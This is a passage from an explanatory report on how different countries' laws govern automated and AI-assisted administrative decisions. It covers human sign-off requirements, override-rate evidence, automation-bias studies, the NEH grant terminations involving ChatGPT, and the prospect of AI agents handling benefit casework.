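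The administration has also dismissed people by citing only Article II of the Constitution, which gives executive power to the president. If citing Article II were enough, an agency could send the same letter to anybody without inventing a performance problem. According to Wagner's *Judge* (2026), Judge Jesse Furman in New York rejected the argument in October 2026, holding that such firings violated civil service law and the separation of powers.

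### Fewer officials

About 426,000 full-time federal employees left in the first 18 months of Trump's second term, according to a Washington Post analysis described in The Daily Beast's *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Historic Exodus Under Trump Revealed*. About 85% resigned or retired, and roughly 32,000 were fired. Nearly 121,000 left in September 2025 alone, when the resignation and early-retirement offers took effect. After new hiring and reinstatements, the workforce was about 255,000 (12%) smaller in June 2026 than in December 2024.

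A resignation offer reduces staff with less legal risk than a dismissal because the employee chooses to leave. It is also hard to undo. In July 2026 an appeals judge asked what would happen if a court struck down the "Fork in the Road" deferred resignation programme more than a year after people had accepted it, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Wary Of Reinstating 'Fork In The Road' Suit*. Newhouse's *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs* (2026) reports an analysis that found agencies had replaced 20,600 of the employees who left under the programme. OPM disputed the findings but said they also showed that agencies had not replaced about 85% of those who left.

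These departures affect the government's other functions, because many acts still need an official to check a file, approve a payment or sign an order. With fewer officials, fewer people are able to refuse, and an agency short of reviewers has a reason to drop the review. The government is also recruiting 1,000 engineers and other specialists to introduce AI, according to UA.News. But the total number of departures does not show how many of those who left had any power to stop an act, because some staff, such as nurses, do not sign documents like deportation orders.

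Staff cuts can also leave a government less able to act. In July 2025, after floods in Texas, as many as 84% of calls to FEMA's helpline went unanswered. FEMA had cut its reserve of call staff by about half earlier that year, according to an official audit cited in Banner and Backbone's *The Government Cut People First. Here's What the Record Shows It Cost*.

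## Which laws require a human official to decide or sign?

Legal systems have taken four approaches to whether software may decide in place of an official. Some forbid full automation unless a statute allows it. Others let a computer decide and treat its output as the official's own decision. Many American laws require approval from a person who holds a particular job. Newer rules call for human review based on how much harm a mistake could do, or only after the decision has taken effect.

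### Automation only where a law allows it

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, added in 2017, allows an authority to issue a decision entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits this and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation (lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). Discretion is a choice between lawful outcomes, so an office that "may" revoke a licence can also leave it in place. A margin of appreciation is room to judge whether a case meets a condition, such as a candidate's suitability for a post, and courts review that judgment only lightly.

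In Germany, a law for the particular field has to permit automation, so the legislature chooses what to automate, and it has chosen little so far. *Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026), a survey of the country's rules, lists broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registration as the few practical examples.

The bar on automating discretionary decisions only roughly matches what software can handle. Whether a project serves the "prevailing public interest" has only one correct answer in law, and a court can check it in full, but an ordinary program could not work it out. Conversely, an official with discretion sometimes has only one lawful option left, and some scholars think an agency may then automate the decision. Bavaria's 2022 digital law has no such bar, but it requires authorities to check their algorithms regularly and to offer non-digital advice and hearings.

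Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies in every member state, gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects for them. An agency can still automate such a decision if a law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but it can be hard to tell which decisions that covers. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated how likely people were to repay a loan, and banks then decided whether to lend. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. A government agency can therefore breach Article 22 even when a member of its staff makes the final decision, if that person relies heavily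 on an automated score.

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied this ruling to a public employment service two weeks later. The service had developed software that sorted jobseekers into groups with high, medium and low prospects, so that advisers could concentrate on the middle group. A lower court had accepted the system because the advisers made the final decision. According to Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, in *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes*, the higher court disagreed because the software's result might still settle the matter in practice, even though the service had told advisers not to accept it without question. The court found no statute that authorised such automated decisions, and sent the case back.

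One commentator cited by Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer objects that the ruling replaced a clear test with an uncertain one. Judges could once ask whether a person had taken part, but now they must assess how strongly the software influenced that person. A citizen may find that influence hard to prove because the agency holds the figures on how often its staff overrule the software. The Court of Justice's February 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* helps somewhat by letting people demand an understandable explanation of how a system used their data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of permitted cases. The proposal kept the exception for decisions authorised by law, so it would change more for lenders than for public agencies.

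Slovakia has no statute that permits a fully automated administrative decision. The constitution allows state bodies to act only as the law lays down, so an agency cannot fully automate a decision without such a statute. Jančát (2025), in *Automation of Processes in Public Administration in Selected Member States*, concludes that Slovak agencies may automate only parts of a procedure, and should look for a clear legal basis even then. In 2021 the Constitutional Court found that the tax authority's automated risk scoring of businesses lacked such a basis. The finding applied whether or not a score led the authority to act. The Czech Republic also has no general permission for full automation, and its procedure act assigns each step of a case to an authorised official.

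### When the law treats the computer's output as the official's

Australia's social security law takes the opposite approach. Under section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, the Secretary, who heads the department, may arrange for computer programs to make decisions under the Secretary's control. A program's decision is "taken to be a decision made by the Secretary". Lawyers call this a deeming clause, and the Migration Act contains a similar one. The clause legally attributes the program's output to an official, so the person affected has a decision to appeal. The decision can still be wrong, as the unlawful cancellations under the Targeted Compliance Framework showed.

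Britain has had a comparable rule since 1998. Section 2 of its Social Security Act allows benefit decisions by an official or by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible".

The German tax code also allows more automation than section 35a. Under section 155(4), tax offices may assess, correct and cancel tax entirely by automated means unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer describe three ways a return can still reach a person. The risk management software may flag it under criteria the tax authority keeps secret, staff may pick it in a random check, or the taxpayer may ask for attention in a special section of the form. German welfare law permits automation in similarly broad terms and does not expressly exclude discretionary decisions.

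Section 28 of Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, allows a decision to be made by one official, by several together, or automatically. Since 2022, municipal boards have also been able to delegate many of their decisions to software. It is debatable whether such a short rule provides the safeguards that Article 22 of the GDPR requires.

Finland wrote detailed rules after a parliamentary ombudsman found in 2019 that the tax administration was making automated decisions without a proper legal basis. Since May 2023, Finnish authorities may automate a case if it needs no individual judgment, or if an official has already supplied that judgment. The software must follow processing rules that people wrote in advance, which excludes a model that works out its own rules from past cases. Anyone who does not get everything they asked for must be able to request a correction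 for free. Before switching the system on, the authority must issue a formal decision that identifies who is responsible for it.

Australia has been considering common standards of this kind since the Robodebt inquiry recommended them, and its government finished consulting on them in January 2025. From 10 December 2026, a narrower change will require agencies to state in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions their computer programs make with personal information.

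### Austria gives up human approval

Austria moved from a strict rule to a permissive one in the autumn of 2026. According to the official notes to the reform (the Nationalrat's *Erläuterungen*), section 18(3) of the General Administrative Procedure Act had required a human to approve each decision. The courts had accepted computer-prepared decisions as long as an authorised person approved their dispatch. Tax law and student grants were among the few exceptions to the human approval requirement.

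An Austrian government bill, the *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz 1991 und das Verwaltungsstrafgesetz 1991 geändert*, adds a section 18a, under which a fully automated written decision needs no approval. The minister or other highest authority in a field decides by regulation which matters qualify. If there is no such regulation, the agency may issue one itself. The lower house, the Nationalrat, passed the bill on 23 September, and the upper house approved it on 8 October.

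To automate decisions under the bill, the agency must test the system before using it, document the test, be able to trace how the system works, be able to intervene, and keep checking the results. It must also publish a list of the matters it automates. Each decision must state that it is fully automated, but it no longer has to name an approving official. A person can cancel the decision by objecting within two weeks, and the agency may not automate the replacement.

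Unlike German law, the bill does not bar the automation of discretionary decisions. The tabloid Heute's *KI statt Beamte* reports, relying on the technology site heise, that the bill covers them. A matter must be suitable for automation, given the facts, the legal questions and the state of the technology. More matters may therefore become suitable as software improves, without another vote in parliament.

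Supporters of the bill expect modest uses. The state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, mentioned fee notices and general subsidies, according to APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026). Muna Duzdar, a Social Democrat, said the aim was to automate the handling of existing data, not to let AI work out the facts of a case. The Freedom Party's Markus Tschank called the bill a blanket authorisation without clear limits. The digital rights group epicenter.works objects more specifically in its *Beilage Offener Brief* that no statute excludes the fields in which a mistake would do most damage to fundamental rights. The bill's text would allow much more than the modest uses supporters expect, so keeping to those uses depends on ministers' restraint.

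The right to object is stronger than most appeals because the person does not have to give reasons and an objection cancels the decision immediately. But it helps only people who open and understand the letter within two weeks.

### Acts that a particular person must approve

The United States has no general statute on automated decisions. Congress has instead required specific people to approve decisions in particular programmes. For example, certifying officers must approve payments and are accountable for them.

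Under section 6751(b) of the tax code, the IRS may not impose a penalty unless the examiner's immediate supervisor, or a designated higher official, has "personally approved (in writing)" the initial decision. Congress added this rule in 1998 to stop examiners from threatening penalties as a bargaining chip. It exempted the standard penalties for filing or paying late, and any other penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means."

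The Tax Court applied the exemption from supervisor approval in *Walquist v. Commissioner* in 2019. An IRS program had calculated that a couple owed more tax, added a 20% penalty and sent the letters without any employee reviewing the penalty. The court upheld the penalty, though an IRS examiner proposing the same one would have needed a supervisor's approval. The exemption makes sense if approval is meant to stop examiners from using penalties as bargaining chips, since a program doesn't negotiate, but less sense if it is meant to catch mistakes. Treasury regulations issued in December 2024 require a supervisor's approval if the taxpayer contests the penalty and an employee considers the response. But they exempt penalties that a computer program proposes by itself, so the exemption could cover more penalties as programs become more capable, with no change in the law.

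States use federal money to provide food aid through the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program. The staff who certify that a household is eligible must work under a merit system, which bases hiring and promotion on competence rather than political loyalty. Federal regulations bar volunteers and other outsiders from interviewing applicants or certifying them. Congress wrote the merit-system rule to prevent patronage, but it now also limits states that want to contract out these tasks. The rule applies to "personnel", so it does not prevent a computer from calculating the benefit. A state that let software certify households with no employee involved would have to argue that the rule restricts which people may certify households but does not require a person to do it.

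In immigration enforcement, an immigration official signs administrative arrest warrants instead of a judge. Under the regulation on these warrants, they "may be issued only by" officers whose job titles it lists. Another regulation lists the officials who may start deportation proceedings. A September 2025 rule gave special agents at the agency that handles immigration applications the authority to make arrests and execute warrants. Software can fill in the warrant form, but if it also issued the warrant, an arrested person could argue that nobody with the power to order the arrest had done so.

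The Appointments Clause of the Constitution applies to all these programmes. It prescribes how the president, courts and heads of departments appoint "Officers of the United States". The Supreme Court defines an officer as someone who holds a continuing position and exercises significant authority under federal law. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Court held that the judges who heard cases inside the Securities and Exchange Commission were officers, so the agency's staff could not appoint them. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), it ruled that the head of the patent office, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, must be able to review patent judges' decisions.

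All these cases concerned people. If the same reasoning applied to software, an agency could argue that the program is only a tool of the officer who adopted it, much as the Australian deeming clause provides. An opponent could reply that a program that weighs evidence and decides cases does an officer's work without being appointed. The tool argument is convincing for a formula that the officer has approved, but weaker for a system whose reasoning in a particular case the officer could not have predicted. *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025) suggests that supervision would matter, and no official reviews a fully automated decision before it takes effect. In that case, the Court held that the health secretary could appoint the members of an expert panel himself, partly because he could review their recommendations before they bound insurers.

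### Review that depends on risk or comes afterwards

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, requires a human to make the final decision when a system falls on the higher two of four impact levels, where the likely effects on people are serious and hard to reverse. Federal departments answer a questionnaire about each system, and the score determines its level. Software may decide without a person's involvement at the lower two levels, where effects are small or moderate and likely to be reversible.

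This arrangement bases the rules on how much is at stake in a decision. The German test does not, even though a decision with no discretion, such as ending a benefit on a fixed date, can still ruin someone. The weakness is that the department fills in the questionnaire about its own system. The government revised the directive in June 2025 and gave departments a year to bring older systems into line. The directive is an instruction from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees the civil service, rather than a statute, so it can be changed without a vote in Parliament.

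Britain used to have the same Article 22 as the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. A public body may now make most significant decisions by computer without a specific law authorising each use. It must tell the person about the decision, let them comment, and have a human review the case if they ask. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

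The act also defines a fully automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". An agency therefore cannot avoid the safeguards by having a clerk press a button, though ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. Agencies used to need permission before automating a decision, but now the person affected has to ask for a human afterwards. This works much better for someone with a wrong tax bill, who can wait for a correction, than for someone who needs a payment to cover this week's rent.

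American agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025 to replace a stricter one from the Biden administration. It applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, binding or similarly significant effect on people. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices, including testing, monitoring, suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, a timely human review for people who want to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, for instance if it would seriously hinder essential work. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and it gives citizens no right they can enforce in court.

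### Can there be a decision if nobody made up his mind?

The Federal Court of Australia had to answer this question in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Mr Pintarich owed income tax and a large amount of interest, and had asked the tax office to waive the interest. In December 2014 an official typed some details into a computer system, which produced a letter from a template. The letter went out without the official reading it. In it, the tax office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, including interest, by the end of January. Pintarich paid on time, but the tax office later told him that the sum had covered only the tax and that he still owed the interest.

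Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision ordinarily involves both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was an outward expression, but the official had not concluded that he would waive the interest. He had therefore made no decision, and the tax office was free to decide differently from what the letter said.

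Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He wrote that the traditional idea of a decision came from a time when only people could make decisions, and that automated systems were already producing a great many. In his view, the law should look at what the agency did and how a reasonable recipient would understand it. Otherwise an official could send a formal letter, wait for the citizen to rely on it, and then disown it because nobody had thought about the contents. He believed this would undermine basic principles of administrative law.

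The majority's ruling has a practical advantage, because if every misprint bound the government, one faulty template could waive a large amount of tax. But the tax office had designed the template and chosen not to have anyone read the letters, so it was better placed than Pintarich to prevent the mistake. The High Court declined to hear his appeal.

The judgment does not undo decisions under statutes with a deeming clause, because the clause treats an official as having made the decision, whereas the letter had no such decision-maker. The judgment matters when an agency automates without a deeming clause. Australia's main judicial review statute lets people challenge "decisions", so the agency could try to defeat a challenge by arguing that no human had decided anything. A court might still declare that a person owes no debt, but the person would need to bring a different kind of claim.

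In German law, a legal act does not need a mental process. Under section 42a of the Administrative Procedure Act, a permit can be deemed granted if the authority fails to answer in time. Scholars cite this rule to argue against the view that an automated decision lacks the necessary human will. The federal government is preparing further rules on deemed permits and hopes to bring them to cabinet by the end of 2026, according to its progress report (Bundesregierung, 2026).

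### What happens when the required person is missing

A void act has no legal effect from the beginning, and nobody has to obey it. A voidable act binds everyone until a court or the agency sets it aside, and it usually becomes final if nobody challenges it in time. The difference matters most when an agency breaks a rule in thousands of cases at once, because few of the people affected will sue.

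| What went wrong | Legal result | What the person affected has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Germany: no law allowed the automation | Unlawful, but usually not void | Object in time, normally within a month |
| Germany: software decided a matter that involved discretion | Unlawful in substance, possibly void | Object in time, to be safe |
| Austria before the reform: no human approved the decision | No decision in law | Persuade the agency or a court that this is so |
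| US tax: no supervisor approved a penalty that needed approval | A court cancels the penalty | Contest the penalty |
| US: the official was improperly appointed | New hearing before a properly appointed official | Raise the point in time |
| Canadian directive or US memorandum ignored | No automatic effect on the decision | Find another legal ground |

German law is less protective than the strict wording of section 35a suggests. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer explain that most scholars regard a missing legal basis as an error of form, which a court may disregard if the error clearly made no difference to the outcome. But the agency cannot repair an automated decision by having an official approve it later, so it would have to start a new procedure.

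Even a void decision can stop a benefit until somebody recognises that it is void. The recipient must first suspect that no official was involved, and the letter may not show this. German law lets agencies leave the official's name and signature off computer-produced decisions. The GDPR requires an agency to disclose that it makes fully automated decisions, but the agency can do so in a privacy notice that few people read. The label that Austria will print on each decision is an easy improvement.

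A strict rule that voids any decision without a human author can also hurt citizens. It lets a recipient ignore a demand, but it also lets an agency disown a favourable letter, which is how Pintarich lost. Austria's bill gives the agency two months to cancel or change an automated decision, though it must spare the recipient's acquired rights as far as possible. The citizen has only two weeks to object. APA-OTS's *KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026) reports a complaint from Elisabeth Kittl of the Greens that the agency's power to cancel or change decisions leaves people unsure whether they can rely on them.

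## Does a required signature mean that a person decides?

A law can require an official to approve a decision, but the official may approve it without reading the file. Figures on how often officials overrule software suggest that many approve decisions this way, although this evidence is weaker than it first appears.

### How often officials overrule the software

From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could get. A counsellor interviewed the person, typed in the answers and could change the resulting profile. Counsellors changed the profile in fewer than 1% of cases, according to figures published by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Poland scrapped the system in 2019.

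The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) compensates veterans for disabilities caused by military service. Its raters express each disability as a percentage, and software suggests the figure. In 2014 raters overrode the software in less than 2% of 1.4 million rating decisions, according to Reason's *Robo-Bureaucrats*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. Managers who wanted faster approvals pressed raters to accept the suggested figure. The system also flagged overrides to supervisors, who then had to handle complaints from veterans.

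Mark Adams, who had reviewed claims in Kansas for more than twenty years, tested the software before he retired in 2012. *WSJ Says New VA Disability Calculators Too Veteran Friendly*, a post on a veterans' website, quotes the newspaper's account. Adams picked a mental health case at random and entered only the symptoms the veteran had reported. In less than three minutes, the software rated the man 70% disabled. Adams then started again and spent an hour adding evidence from the file, including medical records that did not support such severe symptoms. The rating was still 70%, but he thought a human rater would have settled on 30%.

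This was one case, and the 30% was Adams's own estimate, but it suggests why a rater might accept a figure she doubts. Spending an hour on the file to lower the figure would only get her override flagged and perhaps anger the veteran. If she leaves it alone, a veteran who is paid too much is unlikely to appeal.

### Why the override rate proves little

A low override rate may simply mean that the software is usually right. Suppose it processes 1,000 cases and gets 20 wrong:

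| What the reviewer does | Override rate | Wrong results afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 20 |
| Finds and corrects every error | 2% | 0 |
| Overrides 20 cases at random | 2% | About 39 |
| Corrects 15 errors but also changes 35 correct results | 5% | 40 |

The reviewer who finds every error overrides decisions at the same rate as the one who picks cases at random. The reviewer who overrides most often does more harm than one who never looks at the cases.

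Real overrides can also be mistakes. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026) estimates that staff made about 50,800 overrides in six months of 2024. In roughly 26,600 of them, a claims processor overrode a warning, such as one that a decision would compensate the same symptoms twice. About 5,200 of these were wrong, and in another 4,700 the processor was right but gave no valid reason. One processor ignored a warning against re-examining a veteran and kept his disability rating at 100% when the rules called for 10%. This cost about $16,000 in overpaid benefits and $490 for an unnecessary examination.

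The inspectors found no errors in the 46 other overrides they sampled, 24 of which changed a calculated disability rating. The benefits administration's staff later judged only about 64% of such rating changes accurate. At that rate, a sample of 24 would be extremely unlikely to contain no errors, so the two groups probably reviewed different kinds of cases or applied different standards.

Both reviews examined only cases in which somebody had overruled the system. When an official approves too readily, her mistakes are among the other cases, and there can be many of them. MOAA's *VA's Automated Benefits System Made Errors in 27% of High Blood Pressure* describes a 2023 watchdog report on a separate VA system, which gathers evidence for claims. An official who objected to only 2% of results with a 27% error rate would miss nearly all the mistakes.

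An agency can test whether its reviewers pay attention by planting errors. At American airports, software inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A benefits agency could put files with known mistakes among the real ones, as long as it removed them before they took effect. It could also have experts re-examine a random sample of all decisions, including those reviewers approved, and compare how often reviewers override correct and incorrect results.

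The time spent on each case is easier to measure, but it can only show that a review did not happen. An official who approves a twenty-page file in ten seconds has not read it, but a file left open for an hour may also be unread. The official who took fifteen minutes to approve ending 735 students' SEVIS records could have decided to treat everyone on the list alike, but he could not have judged each student's case. Approving a list in bulk is therefore a decision about a category of people, which is enough if the law allows decisions by category but not if it requires a finding about each person.

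The VA has done little to learn from its raters' overrides. Starting in January 2018, its quality teams were told to review them, but the benefits administration dropped the procedure a year later because the lists of overrides were hard to work with and most overrides seemed correct. When the VA Office of Inspector General visited four regional offices, one reported more than 15,000 overrides still awaiting review. The VA has agreed to resume the reviews.

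### What experiments have found

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice despite signs that it is wrong. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for it in three Dutch experiments, published in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants made decisions about teachers' contracts. They saw either an algorithm's or a human expert's prediction of how a teacher would perform, along with evidence that contradicted it.

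In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm's advice than the expert's. The second, with 904 people, had the same result. But participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from software or a person. The researchers call this selective adherence. A human reviewer may therefore correct the software's errors about some groups and let through its errors about others.

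The third experiment used 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits affair, then recent, had made officials more alert to discrimination. None of the three experiments shows that people review advice well, since participants may have trusted the algorithm and the expert equally but too much. Survey participants also didn't face the backlog and the impatient manager that a VA rater did.

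Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a risk score to help hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a software fault made some of the scores wrong, which created something close to a planted-error test with real staff. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's permission to depart from it. The workers did not know about the fault, but they could form their own view from the caller's account and the family's records. HMRC's temporary staff had no such additional information, only the travel data.

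In a newer study of language models, *LLMs in Social Services*, Jennah Gosciak and colleagues gave difficult questions about American food aid to caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. Without help, the caseworkers answered about 49% correctly. Suggestions from a nearly perfect chatbot raised their accuracy by 27 percentage points, so they still rejected a good deal of correct advice. They also accepted some wrong suggestions that the researchers had planted, and accuracy fell most on easy questions, which caseworkers without a chatbot usually got right.

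Better software may also make reviewers less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters AI advice of varying quality. Recruiters with better AI put in less effort and assessed applicants less accurately than those with worse AI.

There is little evidence on judges. In a field trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge saw a risk score in a randomly chosen half of cases. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues report in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* that the score did not make decisions on cash bail more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the score or with a language model would have made them worse. The trial covered one judge, who never used the language model, so it is weak evidence of how judges would treat a chatbot's advice.

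It can also be hard to say which decision is accurate. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave the language model GPT-4o a mock war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had already decided. The model followed precedent, while the judges were swayed by how sympathetic the defendant seemed. If one of those judges had overruled the model's draft, lawyers would disagree about whether her change made the decision more or less accurate.

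### Can human oversight make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that, on the evidence, people are bad at the oversight they require. The policies then make faulty systems look safe, so an agency can adopt software that nobody would accept if it acted alone. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the caseworker who clicked "approve" and not on the managers who bought the system.

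Green wants to keep people involved. He wants agencies to explain, before they use an algorithm, why it is suitable for the decision, and to show by experiment that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

One reply is that imperfect review is still better than none. Michigan's fraud findings were wrong about half as often when staff had played some part as when they had played none, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Allegheny County's hotline workers also did better than one would expect from Green's general conclusion. Green could answer that Michigan should not have been running a fraud system that was wrong so often even with staff involved, and that their involvement made the system easier to defend.

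Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. Somebody may also be there to explain a decision, treat the person affected with respect, take responsibility or slow things down. A reviewer who misses most errors may still do some of these jobs. But they warn that a law should specify which job the reviewer is meant to do, because a reviewer hired to take the blame needs different powers from one hired to find mistakes.

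Green's remedy also has a practical gap. An agency can publish a plan for a system it intends to buy, but an employee can paste a spreadsheet into a public chatbot before the agency has published any plan.

### The humanities grants

Something like this happened in March 2025 at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds research, museums and archives. Panels of experts assess each application, then staff and a council of private citizens make recommendations to the chairperson, who decides. One senior official who had worked there for about twenty years could remember only a couple of terminated grants. The government terminated more than 1,400 in early April. McMahon (2026), in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a federal court ruling from New York, reconstructs who read what.

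| Who | What they had in front of them | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| NEH staff | Grants awarded since January 2021 | Rated how closely each related to diversity policies, environmental justice or "gender ideology" |
| Justin Fox, DOGE | Short descriptions and ChatGPT's answers about them | Compiled the lists and sent the letters |
| Nate Cavanaugh, DOGE | Short descriptions, grant amounts and unspent balances | Helped choose the grants |
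| Michael McDonald, acting chairman of the NEH | The lists, with a one-line reason for many grants | Asked DOGE to spare some grants, then let it use his name |

Fox used ChatGPT to assess grants that NEH staff had found unrelated to any of these subjects. He pasted in a short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. The answer had to begin with yes or no and stay under 120 characters. He did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT understood it. ChatGPT answered yes for an edition of ancient Roman laws, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and old radio recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. Neither Fox nor Cavanaugh read the applications.

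The government could not name one grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT. A lack of overrides would prove little by itself, but ChatGPT's answers were often absurd, and nobody had looked at anything that could have corrected them.

ChatGPT may have affected the reasons given for cancelling grants more than which grants were cancelled. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years. About 1,057 of the listed grants were marked as related to DEI, so about 420 were cancelled without that label. McDonald testified that the aim was "a clean slate".

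McDonald did think about the lists, and on 1 April he wrote to Fox that grants with no DEI component should continue, but added that "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the request. DOGE staff then drafted the letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an address outside the NEH. McDonald did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. Unlike the VA's raters, who could overrule a result but had good reasons not to, McDonald objected but had no power to overrule the result.

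The government argued in court that McDonald had been the final decision-maker and that any bias in the labels came from ChatGPT. McMahon rejected both arguments on 7 May 2026. She called McDonald's name "a fig leaf" and held that the government was responsible for a tool it had chosen and instructed. She also held that the terminations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them.

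She ordered the government to withdraw the letters and barred it from giving the money to others because of the letters. The order does not require immediate payment. The Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University writes that the NEH has begun to restore the grants, but *NEH announces $41M in new grants* (Veltman, 2026) reported in late July that it was still unclear when the money would go out.

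### What a signature still does

The signature on these letters gave the plaintiffs someone to question, even though it did not show that McDonald had decided anything. The law gives the chairperson authority over grants, so the court could ask whether he had used it. When lawyers showed him the entries, he admitted under oath that some of the reasons made no sense. He could not explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled others.

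Questioning him would have been less useful without the documents. The government at first gave the court 27, and none mentioned ChatGPT. After the judge ordered it to produce the rest, it handed over about 3,700 more. A law that requires a signature therefore works better if the agency must also keep a record of what the official saw, including any chatbot prompts and answers.

A required signature also gives an official a chance to refuse. Fox wrote to McDonald on 31 March that DOGE would prefer him to "remain on our side" but that he should say if he was "no longer interested". The judge took this to mean that DOGE would go ahead with or without him. If McDonald had refused, the grants might still have ended, but the letters would have gone out without his consent, the only consent the law required, and the grant recipients could have cited this on the first day of their lawsuit.

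An official's refusal is more effective if the act cannot go ahead without her. If the act only requires a name typed at the bottom of an email, someone else can type it. But a certifying officer must approve a federal payment in the Treasury's system with her own credentials, so if she refused, her superiors would have to persuade her, replace her or change the system.

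## What could AI agents take over that older software could not?

Most of the software described so far, from Dutch tax assessments to Robodebt, applied fixed rules to data already typed into fields. Caseworkers still handled the cases that did not fit, such as a child born abroad or a claimant with an unusual excuse. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks using software tools. It can read a letter or a medical report, so it could take over some of the work that earlier automation left to people.

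### From decision trees to agents

Programmers have tried to automate legal judgment since the 1980s. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the first legal expert systems turned statutes into decision trees. Like the Dutch systems, these could handle fixed tests, such as twenty weeks of employment, but not terms such as "good cause". Experts also had to translate each provision by hand, and the systems could not adapt when the law changed. But if a required fact was missing, they stopped rather than guessing.

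A language model can work from the statute, the agency's guidance and the case file as ordinary text, so nobody has to translate the law into code first. A plain chatbot only answers questions, but an agent can also act. Varghese's *Agentic AI is coming to UAE government services* gives the example of a visa renewal, in which the agent takes a single request, checks whether the person is eligible, retrieves existing records, flags missing documents, submits the application and pays the fee.

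Suppose Daniel, a warehouse worker, applies for a disability benefit after injuring his back. The law requires five years of contributions and a condition that prevents him from doing any suitable work. A claimant who misses a medical examination without a good reason loses the claim. Daniel missed his and wrote that his painkillers had made him too drowsy to travel. His file contains reports from two doctors who disagree.

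| Step | Rule-based program | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Check contributions | Counts the years in the register | Runs the same program |
| Assess the medical evidence | Uses only the codes and scores that someone has typed in | Reads both reports and notices that one predates his operation |
| Fill a gap | Rejects the claim as incomplete or sends it to a caseworker | Writes to the surgeon for the missing report |
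| Consider the missed examination | Ends the claim or sends it to a caseworker | Compares his letter with the prescription and the agency's guidance |
| Give reasons | Inserts a standard paragraph | Drafts an explanation that refers to Daniel's own evidence |
| Decide | Applies the formula | Recommends a result, or enters it if the agency has given it access |

An agent can take the last step, ending Daniel's claim, only if the agency lets it write to the benefits database. If it can only read the database, an official has to make the decision. The law may forbid the agent from ending the claim even if it is good at the job, as Germany's general rule does when a decision involves discretion.

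A fluent explanation can also hide poor reasoning. According to *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026), a language model can produce a plausible assessment of a benefit claim, but there is no guarantee that its reasoning follows the statute or that similar applicants get the same answer. The paper proposes using the language model to extract facts from the file and a separate probabilistic model, with a node for each legal condition, to calculate whether the person qualifies. Daniel could then see which condition he had failed and dispute that finding, though the language model might still have misread his surgeon's report.

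### How well do models handle casework?

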